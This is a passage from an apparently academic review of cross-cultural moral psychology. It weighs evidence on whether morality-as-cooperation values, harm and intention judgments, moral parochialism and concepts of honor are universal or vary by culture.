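The method also doesn't distinguish praise from criticism, so a paragraph describing help for one's family as bad would get the same score as one describing it as good. The study is therefore evidence of how widely ethnographers discuss the seven values, but the claim that people everywhere approve of them still depends on the hand-coded passages.

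### Whose grouping the coders found

People may approve of all seven behaviours without dividing conduct into those seven kinds. Suppose a hunter gives meat to his brother, to an elder and to a neighbour who fed him last month. A researcher using the codebook would classify these gifts under kin, deference and reciprocity. Other villagers might praise all three as generosity and see no important difference between them.

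A disagreement among the coders suggests that this happens. The third coder counted sharing in general as dividing a disputed resource, and so found 148 cases that Curry and Mullins had not. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the ethnographies contain ample praise for sharing and condemnation of stinginess. They often could not code these passages because they could not tell whether people were sharing with kin, their group, friends or anyone at all. The ethnographers may have left that detail out, or many societies may have a category of generosity that cuts across the seven.

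*Xiao* raises a similar difficulty, because knowing the elements of a concept does not tell an outsider exactly what it covers. Alfano and colleagues consider filial piety a "moral molecule" that combines family values and deference. That describes much of what the *Classic of Filial Piety* requires, but it would be hard to predict from either element that a man fails in *xiao* by getting hurt in a brawl.

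Curry and colleagues come closest to answering this objection by citing a questionnaire study in which people's values varied along seven separate dimensions, as the theory predicts. Like the foundations questionnaires, that study is only indirect evidence of how people group acts.

The ethnographic record is also selective, because ethnographers decide what to write down. Alfano and colleagues found one ethnographer who reported that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, and another who reported that they recognize no moral obligation to reciprocate. The second quotes a Navajo who thanked him by saying "you can do it again some day".

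Curry and colleagues reply that gaps in the record probably make the seven values look rarer than they are, because they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). This addresses the concern that some values went unrecorded, but not that visitors tend to notice virtues they already have words for. However, anthropologists have every reason to report a society that despises courage or loyalty, and none appears among the 60 societies studied. The !Kung San of southern Africa come closer than most to despising courage, but their ethnographer's account describes indifference to bravery in battle rather than condemnation of it. She wrote that they attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers.

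Another difficulty is that societies are not independent of one another. Francis Galton raised this objection in the 1880s to a study of marriage customs by the anthropologist Edward Tylor, and anthropologists still call it Galton's problem. Some of the societies Tylor had counted separately might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. If ten villages learn a rule from one missionary, together they provide only one piece of evidence about what gives rise to the rule.

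The archive's designers chose the 60 societies partly to reduce this problem. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that it remains and recommend statistical methods that can correct for it in a larger sample. Borrowing would not make a rule that every society has any less universal, but it would make the rule's presence everywhere much weaker evidence that each society arrived at it by solving the same problem.

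### Taboos about cows, kidneys and corpses

*Current Anthropology* published the study with comments from other scholars, several of whom argue that people moralize many things besides cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom mentions the treatment of corpses and a man who has sex with a pig, and doubts that anyone objects to the man because he is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the ban on killing cows in India and the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that both parties want.

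Curry and colleagues reply that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family, as symbols of the group, as benefactors who deserve gratitude or as signs of wealth. They also suggest explanations of sexual morality under all seven headings. Adultery, for example, may break a contract, and elopement may defy the elders who arrange marriages. They offer these as hypotheses for further research, and some may be right. But if one taboo can fit four categories, the theory does little to identify what kind of wrong a violation is. The widow in Bhubaneswar who gives up fish could be showing loyalty to her husband, deference to her elders or solidarity with her caste.

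Apparent counterexamples are also easy to explain away. Curry and colleagues hold that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of a greater opportunity for cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Since almost any act gets in the way of something, researchers would have to specify in advance which form of cooperation should take priority. In his comment, the philosopher David Wong makes the related point that "cooperation" may be too broad to determine which forms suit which conditions.

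### Free lists and divided money

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by letting the people they study name moral qualities themselves. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list what makes someone a good or a bad person. The sites ranged from communities of foragers and herders to places where people depend entirely on markets. Certain themes recurred in places far apart, such as generosity and honesty as good qualities and theft and violence as bad ones. People also listed concerns particular to one place.

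These answers are better evidence of what people consider important without prompting than the coded ethnographies are. They also don't depend on a word for "moral", since Wierzbicka thinks every language can express "good" and "bad". But the researchers had to decide which answers to combine under one heading, and Curry's scheme would again break up "generosity". Participants also played a game in which they could secretly cheat to favour some people over others. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more likely to follow the rules, so the lists are a poor guide to behaviour.

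Researchers use economic games to study what people do when money is at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with another, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any amount and the first would offer as little as possible. Henrich and colleagues organized this and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* reports that the prediction based on self-interest failed in all of them.

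Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers in industrialized societies typically average about 44%. In societies where people traded more in markets and their work depended more on cooperation, they cooperated more in the games. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) also found, in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, that individuals' economic and demographic characteristics did not explain how they played, but that their play often resembled patterns of everyday life.

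Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players offered more than half the money, and others rejected such offers. In these communities, anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour, which the giver may call in at an awkward time. An American student would probably see an offer of 60% as generous, while an Au villager may see it as a debt. The researchers inferred this explanation from local customs, but if they are right, the same offer is a different kind of act in the two places.

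### Markets and universalist values

Fifteen societies are too few to separate the influence of markets from other differences between groups such as whale hunters and Amazonian farmers. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, tested the connection using the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued which of 2,564 motifs, such as stories or images, occur in each group's oral tradition. Enke measured the importance of markets by how many of 30 concepts, such as "trade" and "money", appear in those motifs. He measured moral universalism by how often concepts such as justice, fairness and tolerance appear compared with group-based concepts such as family, homeland and obedience.

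Groups that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism, after Enke controlled for continent and for how much folklore Berezkin had recorded. The partial correlation was only 0.22, so much of the variation in universalism has other sources. To deal with Galton's problem, Enke treated groups in the same language subfamily as non-independent when calculating his margins of error. The connection also held when he compared only groups living within 100 kilometres of each other.

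Universalist values might encourage trade instead of resulting from it. Enke therefore used two predictors of markets that a group's morals are unlikely to have caused: distance from historical trade routes and the ecological diversity of the group's homeland, since people in different environments have different goods to exchange. Groups that these factors predicted would have more developed markets also had more universalist values, which suggests that markets affect morals.

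Enke calls this evidence tentative. It depends on the assumption that trade routes influenced morals only through trade, but missionaries travelled the same routes as merchants, and religions may have spread universalist ideas directly. Ecological diversity is less open to this objection, and Enke found similar results when he used it alone. A more basic weakness is that the word counts ignore context, so a tale mocking fairness raises a group's universalism score as much as one praising it.

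Even with these limits, Enke's results match what morality-as-cooperation predicts. Curry and colleagues predicted that societies would give most weight to the kinds of cooperation they depend on most, but could not test this because their codes recorded only whether a value was present. They suggested that fairness was rare in their 60 societies partly because people there dealt more with relatives, neighbours and elders than with mobile strangers of equal status. People who trade with other communities deal with such strangers regularly, and in their folklore, fairness and justice are more prominent relative to family and obedience.

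## Harm and intention as candidates for a shared core

Curry's seven categories do not include harm, although people at field sites far apart named violence as a trait of a bad person. Many psychologists would put harm first. A ban on harming others seems an obvious candidate for a universal core, but whether it qualifies depends on what counts as harm and on whether people everywhere care if the harm was intended.

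### Three meanings of "harm"

The narrowest definition of harm is bodily injury. Observers from any culture can agree that an arm is broken, so the category has clear boundaries, but it matches moral judgment poorly. People accept the injuries of surgery and tattooing, and they condemn many acts that cause no injury. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, asked people in ten societies how badly various acts affected the victim. On average, participants rated a theft as worse for the victim than a blow.

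The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more widely, as a setback to someone's interests. This definition covers theft, slander and cheating, and every society probably condemns some such setbacks. But, as Shweder argued, a society must first settle who can be harmed and how, for example whether a dead husband still has an interest in what his widow eats.

The widest definition of harm counts any suffering that the person judging perceives, whether the sufferer is a neighbour, an ancestor, a nation or a soul. Under this definition, almost any act that people condemn has a victim, so the claim that people everywhere condemn harm is very likely true but uninformative.

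### The moral dyad

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein base a theory of all moral judgment on perceived harm. In this theory, called dyadic morality, people compare an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent makes a vulnerable victim suffer. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Kicking a puppy matches the template closely, while skidding a car on ice into a lamp post hardly matches it at all.

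Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, argue that intention, causation and suffering are universal elements of thought, which people use to construct perceptions of harm that depend on their culture. They think many different values, including purity, can arise this way from a common moral mind. In a passage from his book *Outraged*, quoted by Deseret News (2025), Gray calls feelings of harm "the master key of morality" and applies this even to so-called harmless wrongs. He thinks people who condemn the man with the chicken in Haidt's story perceive a victim, even though Haidt intended the story to have none.

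The best recent evidence on how people can share the template and still disagree comes from politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies of whom people consider especially vulnerable to mistreatment. They sort the possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals and conservatives differ in how vulnerable they assume these groups are, and these differences usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations do. Researchers could easily extend the method to other cultures, for example by asking people in Bhubaneswar how vulnerable a dead man's spirit is.

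The cross-cultural evidence is weaker. Gray and Pratt point out that ethnographies of moral values share a focus on harm, but people can consider an act harmful without thinking it wrong for that reason. More direct tests have given mixed results. Harm separated "immoral" acts from merely "wrong" ones far less sharply in China than in the United States, and in Ulan Bator it was unfairness that predicted the moral signature. Piazza and Sousa (2019), in *What makes people think an action is morally wrong?*, argue that people weigh several considerations and that injustice may be the most important. Drilling a tooth is painful but not unjust, whereas an examiner who quietly passes a friend acts unjustly even though nobody may suffer noticeably.

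Even a strong correlation between perceived harm and condemnation also does not show which causes the other. As Haidt suspected after his interviews, people may see harm in an act because they already condemn it. Gray and Schein accept that this happens. In experiments published in 2014 with Adrian Ward, they found that people saw victims in acts designed to have none, and they argued that because this perception was intuitive, it could not be a rationalization worked out afterwards. But a quick perception can still depend on a prior feeling that the act is wrong.

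Condemnation also seems to affect how people perceive the agent. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Mark Alicke in which a speeding driver causes an accident. Participants judged the driver's state of mind more harshly, for example as more reckless, if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. In Joshua Knobe's studies, people said that a side effect was intentional if it harmed the environment but not if it helped. If disapproval can lead people to infer both an intention and a victim, finding the two together in every culture would show how people describe wrongs, but not what makes them consider an act wrong. As with the widow, a better test would ask people to suppose that nobody suffers.

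### Accidents in ten societies

In most Western research, intention matters a great deal, though more for some moral judgments than others. Kupfer and colleagues explain that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, so they consider a failed attempt to hurt someone as wrong as a successful one. When they assign blame and punishment, they also consider the damage. Barrett and colleagues tested whether intention matters in this way everywhere.

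Researchers interviewed 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. The small-scale societies included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Each participant heard four stories, in which a man strikes someone, steals a bag, poisons the village well or eats a forbidden food. In one version he acts deliberately and in another by accident, for instance because he mistakes the bag for his own. Two other versions leave out his intention but give him either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how severely he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

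The deliberate and motivated versions had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent". Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. If half the participants called an accident at least "bad" (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would say the same of a high-intent version (odds of 5 to 1). The multiplier was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo, where the effect was not quite statistically significant.

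Societies differed widely around this average. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba or in Yasawa. In these two societies and among the Hadza, it made little or no difference to judgments of theft and poisoning, which participants across the ten societies considered the most harmful of the four acts. Yasawa was the only place where intention had no detectable effect in any of the stories. The study averaged 32 people per society, and only about half of them heard the high-intent version of a given story, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in Yasawa. It is much less likely to have missed an effect as large as the one in Los Angeles.

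Barrett and colleagues found that societies differed most over whether intention matters in theft. They hardly differed over eating forbidden food, where intention made little difference anywhere. One might expect more agreement about intention in theft, where the harm is obvious, than in breaking a taboo.

The poisoned well can be interpreted in two ways, with different implications for whether people share a concept of wrongful harm. The Himba and the Yasawans may think that anyone who poisons a well has done the same wrong, whatever he believed. Or they may agree with people in Los Angeles that a reasonable mistake is an excuse, but think this one was unreasonable. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, suggest the second interpretation. People who depend on scarce water may feel that putting anything into the communal supply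 is dangerous, so a man who poisons it by accident has still been reckless. Researchers could test this by adding precautions to the story. If the man first gave some of the powder to his own goats and they were unharmed, people who excuse reasonable mistakes should judge him less harshly.

### Which excuses people accept

Barrett and colleagues also told participants about a man who hits another man and has a possible excuse. Depending on the version, he is defending himself, needs to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire, has a history of mental illness, wrongly thinks he is breaking up a real fight, or believes that hitting weak people is good because it toughens them.

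Self-defence and the fire greatly reduced condemnation in virtually every society, often to a neutral rating. This was true even in Yasawa, where intention had seemed irrelevant. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa praised the man who defended himself. They also treated mental illness and mistakes as strong excuses, while people in Yasawa did not accept either as an excuse. People in every society refused to excuse the man for having different moral beliefs.

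The excuses that worked everywhere involved something a bystander could see, such as an attacker or a fire. A bystander can't see a mistaken belief and must take the person's word for it. That may be why Yasawans make allowances for emergencies but not for mistakes.

### Kinship and other people's minds

Yasawa lies in a region where ethnographers have reported norms of "mental opacity", which hold that people cannot know, or should not discuss, what others are thinking. Parents who follow such a norm may point out to a child that someone is crying without mentioning sadness. Barrett and Saxe describe a 2019 study by Rita McNamara and colleagues that compared indigenous Fijians on Yasawa with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups did. But when the researchers prompted participants to focus on a character's thoughts, the Yasawans'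 judgments changed the most. They can evidently take thoughts into account, even if they do not usually do so when they judge an act.

The idea that other people's minds are opaque may also reflect suspicion, because someone caught with his neighbour's bag has good reason to claim that he took it by mistake. Among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, people in legal disputes argue that only God can know why someone committed an offence. Yet the anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that Ku Waru parents and young children talk about lying and deceit much more often than North American families do. He thinks the opacity norm is a reminder to distrust what others say about their own intentions.

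Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment across societies* (2020), look to family structure for an explanation. Kinship is intensive where it determines whom people marry, where they live and whose side they must take in a quarrel. They suggest that people in such societies gain less from studying one another's motives because they cannot easily choose new partners. Judging by outcomes may also help keep the peace within the group. People may also consider the intentions of insiders but ignore those of outsiders, much as strong partisans in the United States are less willing to excuse political opponents who have an innocent explanation.

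In a feud, the killer's intention may not matter. An ethnographer reported that the Nivkh of eastern Siberia avenged every killing, intentional or not, and would accept the death of any male member of the killer's clan. Curtin and colleagues looked for similar rules in the archive that Curry used. Of 38 societies with relevant information, 16 had some form of strict liability, which imposes the same penalty whether or not the offender meant any harm. Of 71 with information on collective guilt, 45 held groups responsible for what their members did. In Barrett's ten societies, people excused accidents and mistakes less where kinship was more intensive. But ten societies are too few to separate the effect of kinship from the effects of conditions that tend to accompany it, such as the absence of courts where strangers judge strangers by explicit standards of evidence.

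Barrett and Saxe object to ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions, because most strict rules apply only to particular offences. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet intention matters to the same people when someone kills a neighbour's chicken. An accident calls for an apology and compensation, while a deliberate killing goes before a village assembly, which can impose further damages. American law also has strict rules. People who keep wild animals are liable for any injury the animals cause, however careful they were, and a business can be liable for accidents nobody in it could have foreseen.

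This objection holds against the claim that some societies ignore intentions altogether, but Curtin and colleagues do not make that claim. People in different societies still judge the same theft or poisoning differently. Every society studied makes both kinds of judgment, but societies differ in which cases they judge each way.

### Wrongs that happen elsewhere

Sousa and his co-authors objected that some participants in Kelly's survey may not have considered the harmful acts unjust. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues chose offences that are harder to defend. They told 237 adults stories about theft, wife beating, rape, an assault on a friend, cheating in a market, a malicious rumour and the bribery of a witness. Participants rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing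 that a local authority had called it "not bad", or that it had happened long ago or in a distant society.

Turiel's theory predicts that the ratings will stay the same. Fessler and colleagues expected them to soften, because condemning people takes effort and makes enemies, and improves a person's reputation mostly at home. They called this tendency moral parochialism. Judgments softened with distance in time and place in all seven societies, and with an authority's approval in four. The effects were strong in Storozhnitsa and small in Yasawa, with California in between.

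In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the same data by counting the responses that changed from wrong to not wrong. The table shows the share that did not change, among responses that initially called the act "bad" or "extremely bad".

| Site | Still wrong if an authority approves | Still wrong if long ago | Still wrong if far away |
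|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 88% | 77% | 84% |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| California | 86% | 90% | 89% |

Most responses stayed the same or became harsher, with the share ranging from 56% to 83% depending on the site and the question. Piazza and Sousa add that an authority's approval may lead people to imagine facts the story left out, such as a reason for the husband's violence. They also note that Fessler and colleagues never asked whether participants still considered the act unjust.

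Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues reply in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that they never predicted people would accept distant wrongs, only that they would condemn them less. When people changed their ratings, they usually softened them. When an authority approved of the act, the share who softened, averaged across the societies, was more than four times the share who hardened. It was more than nine times as large when the act was long ago and more than eleven times as large when it was far away. The softening remained in six of the seven societies when the researchers reduced the scale to "wrong" and "not wrong". They compare their short, hypothetical stories to rubber snakes, arguing that if a quarter of people everywhere were afraid of rubber snakes, that would be good evidence of an evolved fear of real ones.

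The two analyses are compatible, because one concerns the direction of the changes and the other concerns how many people changed. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm in Seoul and Los Angeles* also reports roughly similar levels of softening in the two cities, so the tendency is probably real. But participants who hear the same story again with one new detail may assume that the detail should matter, which would exaggerate the tendency.

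Piazza and Sousa's count is more informative about whether people share moral concepts. Someone who finds a theft three centuries ago less upsetting than one this morning still classifies both as wrong, so softer judgments are mainly evidence about how much weight people give to distant wrongs. A change from "bad" to "neither good nor bad" would be better evidence that people no longer consider a distant act wrong, but in each of the seven societies, most people did not make that change.

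### Harming one person to help many

People may also permit serious harm when it prevents more harm to others. Sheskin, Chevallier and colleagues, in *The Needs of the Many Do Not Outweigh the Needs of the Few* (2018), asked people in Bali, Costa Rica, France, Guatemala, Japan, Madagascar, Mongolia, Serbia and the United States about sacrifices for a group's welfare, either by themselves or by other people. Answers to most questions varied between cultures, but people consistently thought that overall welfare should be maximized when the individuals involved are in equivalent situations. They also consistently thought that harm to individuals should be taken into account, and that some kinds of harm are too serious to impose even if the group would benefit.

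The second judgment, that some harms are too serious, sets a limit whose position can vary. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua readily accept sacrificing one person to save several in trolley problems, where a runaway trolley will kill a group unless someone acts. They may still reject other sacrifices, so this does not contradict Sheskin and colleagues. But it does suggest that people can agree there is a limit without agreeing where it lies. The agreement is then about form, like the agreement that setbacks to interests are bad.

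### How much of wrongful harm people share

The evidence supports a small, specific core. People in every society studied condemn some unprovoked injuries and thefts, and most still do so when the offence is distant or an authority approves. They also excuse a blow struck in self-defence or to prevent a disaster. These findings come from a handful of societies, but those societies include foragers, herders and farmers with little exposure to Western schools or courts, so the findings are stronger evidence than agreement among students would be.

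Outside this core, the four parts of wrongful harm vary to different degrees. Who counts as a victim varies most, because a community's beliefs about spirits, status and vulnerability can widen or narrow the category. Communities also differ widely in how culpable they consider someone for the same offence and in how far they excuse an honest mistake. The scope of the rule varies less than Fessler's averages suggest. This pattern fits constrained variation better than a universal core that includes the whole Western concept of a guilty act. A visitor from Los Angeles could recognize most deliberate wrongs in Yasawa, but would need to be told which accidents people there treat like deliberate ones.

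## Honor: one concept, several, or a local one

An insult causes no physical injury, but in many societies a man who is called a coward must respond or lose something important, which English speakers call his honor. Honor is a thick concept, like *xiao*, and it is a harder test for a universal core than harm is, because scholars do not even agree about what kind of thing honor is.

Many accounts of honor begin with a definition by Julian Pitt-Rivers, a British anthropologist who started fieldwork in southern Spain in 1949. He wrote in 1965 that honor is "the value of a person in his own eyes" and also in the eyes of his society. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), who quote him, point out that this covers self-esteem and reputation but does not mention what either is based on.

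Writers on honor usually have in mind some mixture of good reputation, readiness to answer insults, family standing, sexual modesty and integrity. A person can have some of these without the others. A gangster, for example, may avenge an insult to his cousin but lie to everyone he meets. If honor is a single concept, people who have the concept must see some reason to group these things together.

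### Three communities

In Grazalema, the Andalusian town where Pitt-Rivers worked, the central word was *vergüenza*, which dictionaries translate as "shame". In *From Hospitality to Grace*, Pitt-Rivers (2017) explains that people who have *vergüenza* care about their reputation and are therefore honorable, while those without it are "shameless". Honesty and loyalty were part of honor for everyone, but other requirements depended on sex. A man needed *hombría*, or manliness, to defend himself and his family, while a woman had to preserve her sexual purity. A man's honor depended on the purity of his mother, wife and daughters, not his own. If his wife had an affair, people ridiculed him, not her lover, and said he wore horns.

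The Sarakatsani, Greek shepherds whom John Campbell described in a 1964 book, also divided honor by sex. They spoke of *timi* (honor), *andrismos* (manliness) and *dropi* (sexual shame). *Barren Ground* (Coombe 1990) explains that in Campbell's account, honor belonged mainly to families, which competed for it. Sons tended the sheep and protected the honor of their parents and sisters. A family's prestige depended mostly on what its enemies thought of it, so even hostile families needed each other as judges.

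The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod lived with the Awlad 'Ali, Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert, in the late 1970s and found that their highest value is autonomy. A man gains honor by being independent and responsible for others. Women, young men and poor clients depend on someone else, so they earn respect through *hasham*, a modesty that includes voluntary deference to superiors. Sexual modesty is one part of *hasham*. A married woman veils before men to whom she owes deference, such as her father-in-law, but not before every man.

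All three communities value a woman's sexual modesty, but they connect it to different things. Among the Awlad 'Ali, a bride's veil and a young man's silence in front of his father both show *hasham*, so a villager sorting cards might put them in the same pile. In Grazalema, people thought shyness proper in a woman but were likely to ridicule a man who blushed or seemed timid.

Even within one community, people may have different ideas of honor. Coombe objects that Campbell presents the outlook of dominant men as that of all Sarakatsani. Campbell reports that women told each other they disliked sex, and sympathized with a bride-to-be who said she would take a knife and castrate her husband. He thought that complaints between the sexes reinforced the roles expected of each, but Coombe thinks the women may also have been protesting against the honor code. In Spain, honor varied with rank. In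 his later lecture *Honour*, Pitt-Rivers (1997) observes that the aristocrats with the greatest claim to honor by birth seemed to worry least about their women's sexual reputation.

### Whether "honor" translates the local words

In 1980 the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld argued that "honor" and "shame" are poor translations for a wide variety of local terms. If an ethnographer translates *timi*, *vergüenza* and *hasham* with the same pair of English words, the Mediterranean code of honor and shame they find will be partly a product of the translation. Herzfeld showed that even two Greek villages could use the same word differently. *Egoismos*, or self-regard, was a fault in a village on Rhodes, but men in a Cretan mountain village took pride in it.

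In *What Is Honor?* (2000), Frank Stewart, who studied the customary law of the Sinai Bedouin between 1976 and 1982, defends translating their word *'ard* as "honor". He thinks any speaker of a major European language who learned their dialect would translate it that way. A man offends against another man's *'ard* by seducing his daughter, and loses his own by deserting his companions in a fight. The Bedouin also use *wijh*, "face", as a synonym for *'ard*.

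Stewart argues that honor is a right to be respected as an equal. With the kind that interests him, a person can lose this right entirely but not in part. Keeping it requires following certain rules, and the language has a word or fixed phrase for it. To show that this right differs from both reputation and integrity, he imagines two German aristocrats of the late nineteenth century alone in a room. One calls the other a liar. Because nobody else hears, the insulted man's reputation is safe, and he is as honest as before. By the standards of their class, his honor is still at stake and he must challenge the other man to a duel.

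Stewart's best evidence is a type of contract found among both the Bedouin and late medieval European nobles. When one Bedouin makes a promise to another, a third man may guarantee it by saying, "It is in my *'ard*." If the promise is broken and the guarantor does not make it good, the man who received it may "blacken his face", for example by putting up a black flag near a well. The guarantor then loses his honor unless he responds. European nobles could pledge their honor for a loan in much the same way. If the borrower defaulted, the lender could publish a letter denouncing him, often with a crude picture. One such picture, from Regensburg in about 1490, shows a knight hanging upside down while a small devil attacks him.

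Stewart thinks that Arabs and Europeans invented the pledge of honor independently. If so, both arrived at the fairly specific idea that a person has a single right to respect, which he can stake and lose. But Stewart also finds profound differences between the rules that Bedouin and western Europeans had to follow to keep that right, and concludes that there is no single Mediterranean concept of honor. In the terms of the Twin Earth dispute, the Bedouin word *'ard* and the English word "honor" have similar roles but different extensions.

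His requirement that the language have a word for honor helps in choosing which societies to study, but a street gang with no such word could still treat respect as a right that a member loses by backing down.

### Herds, thieves and insults

In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen try to explain why men in some societies are so ready to answer insults. They argue that herders are more vulnerable to theft than farmers, because a thief can drive off a herd overnight but cannot steal a field. Where the state is too weak to punish thieves, a herder has to deter them himself. Suppose a thief would gain 10 from stealing a man's sheep and lose 30 if the owner came after him. He has reason to steal only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is less than one in three. He can estimate that chance by watching how the owner reacts to a rude remark about his sister,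 so an owner who ignores the remark could lose his sheep.

Nisbett and Cohen proposed that herders from the borderlands of Britain brought this attitude to the American South, where it outlasted herding. With two colleagues, they tested the idea on male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of them in a corridor and called them an obscene name. Among southerners, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in those who were insulted and 42% in those who weren't. Among northerners, it rose by 33% in those who were insulted and 39% in those who weren't. In another experiment, a very large man walked towards each student down the middle of a narrow corridor. Southerners usually stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but those who had just been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

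The samples were small, and southerners who choose a northern university may be unusual. Evidence for the historical explanation is mixed. Nisbett and Cohen reported more homicides by white men in southern counties suited to herding than in farming counties, but Rebekah Chu and colleagues reanalysed the comparison in 2000 and did not find support for that claim. Pauline Grosjean (2014) found that homicide is more common today in southern counties where more Scots and Scots-Irish settled in the eighteenth century. Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke and others found in 2021 that descendants of herding peoples around the world say they are more willing to take revenge.

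These findings make it plausible that herding encourages retaliation, but retaliation is only one part of honor. The Sarakatsani, the Awlad 'Ali and the Sinai Bedouin all kept herds and settled many disputes without the state, yet they connected courage, family and sexual modesty in different ways. A defender of the theory could say that a family unable to protect its daughters looks unable to protect its sheep. That might explain why a man must respond when someone seduces his daughter, but not why the Awlad 'Ali treat a daughter's modesty as a form of deference.

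### Dignity, honor and face

Psychologists who compare whole societies often use a scheme that Angela Leung and Dov Cohen published in 2011. It describes three "cultural logics", each a set of shared beliefs and practices about what gives a person worth and how people should deal with one another. *Are Mediterranean societies "cultures of honor?"* (Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them. In a dignity logic, everyone has equal worth that others cannot easily take away, and people follow their own standards and rely on the law for protection. In a face logic, worth depends largely on how well others think a person fulfils their role, so people value humility, harmony and hierarchy. In an honor logic, worth depends on both self-regard and reputation, and people must claim and defend their worth, often with their family's help.

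Suppose a shopkeeper accuses a customer of stealing. Someone following a dignity logic might think the accusation doesn't affect her worth, and call a lawyer if he keeps making it. With a face logic, she might worry more about who heard it and let a respected third person settle the matter. With an honor logic, she or her brother might confront the shopkeeper at once, because silence would look like an admission.

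Researchers usually associate dignity with English-speaking and northwest European countries, face with East Asia, and honor with the Mediterranean, the Middle East, Latin America and the American South. They had rarely checked whether people in those places think this way before Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and then 5,471 adults in 14. Participants rated statements such as "People should not allow others to insult their family" twice, giving their own view and then estimating how far most people in their society would agree. The table shows how far each region's honor scores were above or below the average of the five regions. Scores can be compared only within a column.

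| Region | Perceived norm, students | Own values, students | Perceived norm, adults | Own values, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Southeast Europe (Greece, Greek Cypriots) | 0.06 | −0.27 | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Latin Europe (Spain, Italy) | −0.17 | −0.53 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| English-speaking countries | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| East Asia (Japan, South Korea) | −0.46 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

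Honor ranked highest in the Middle East and North Africa on every measure. Greeks and Greek Cypriots thought it fairly important to people around them but did not endorse it much themselves, which may mean attitudes there are changing. Spain and Italy did not differ significantly from the English-speaking countries on perceived norms in either survey. Some earlier studies had found Spaniards more concerned with honor than the Dutch, but Vignoles and colleagues note that the Dutch scored unusually low on honor in other research. Spain may have looked like an honor culture because researchers compared it with the Netherlands.

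The students also rated how bad they would feel if they lost various things, and how bad they thought others in their society would feel. The parts of honor did not vary together. Japanese and Korean students were at least as worried as those in the Middle East and North Africa about losing their family's reputation or their own reputation for sexual propriety. Concern about losing integrity did not differ significantly between regions. Men and women also had very similar scores across societies, even for sexual propriety, although young women rated other people's concern about it higher than young men did. The similarity is surprising if honor makes such different demands of the two sexes, but the questions asked how participants would feel about their own conduct, so they could miss the concern of a man in Grazalema who cared much more about his sister's chastity than his own.

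Vignoles and colleagues then looked at four psychological tendencies that earlier research had found in Mediterranean samples. Perceived honor norms statistically accounted for two of them: feeling emotions such as pride and anger more strongly than closeness or shame, and remembering events as an onlooker would see them. They did not account for the other two, and participants' own honor values accounted for none of the four. The analysis covered only 22 groups (men and women in each of 11 societies), so it is limited evidence about causes, but it suggests that living among people who seem to care about honor may affect someone who does not personally care about it.

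Vignoles and colleagues call the label "honor cultures" too simple because the societies around the Mediterranean differ too much from one another, some parts of honor are just as important elsewhere, and honor explains only some of what is distinctive about the region.

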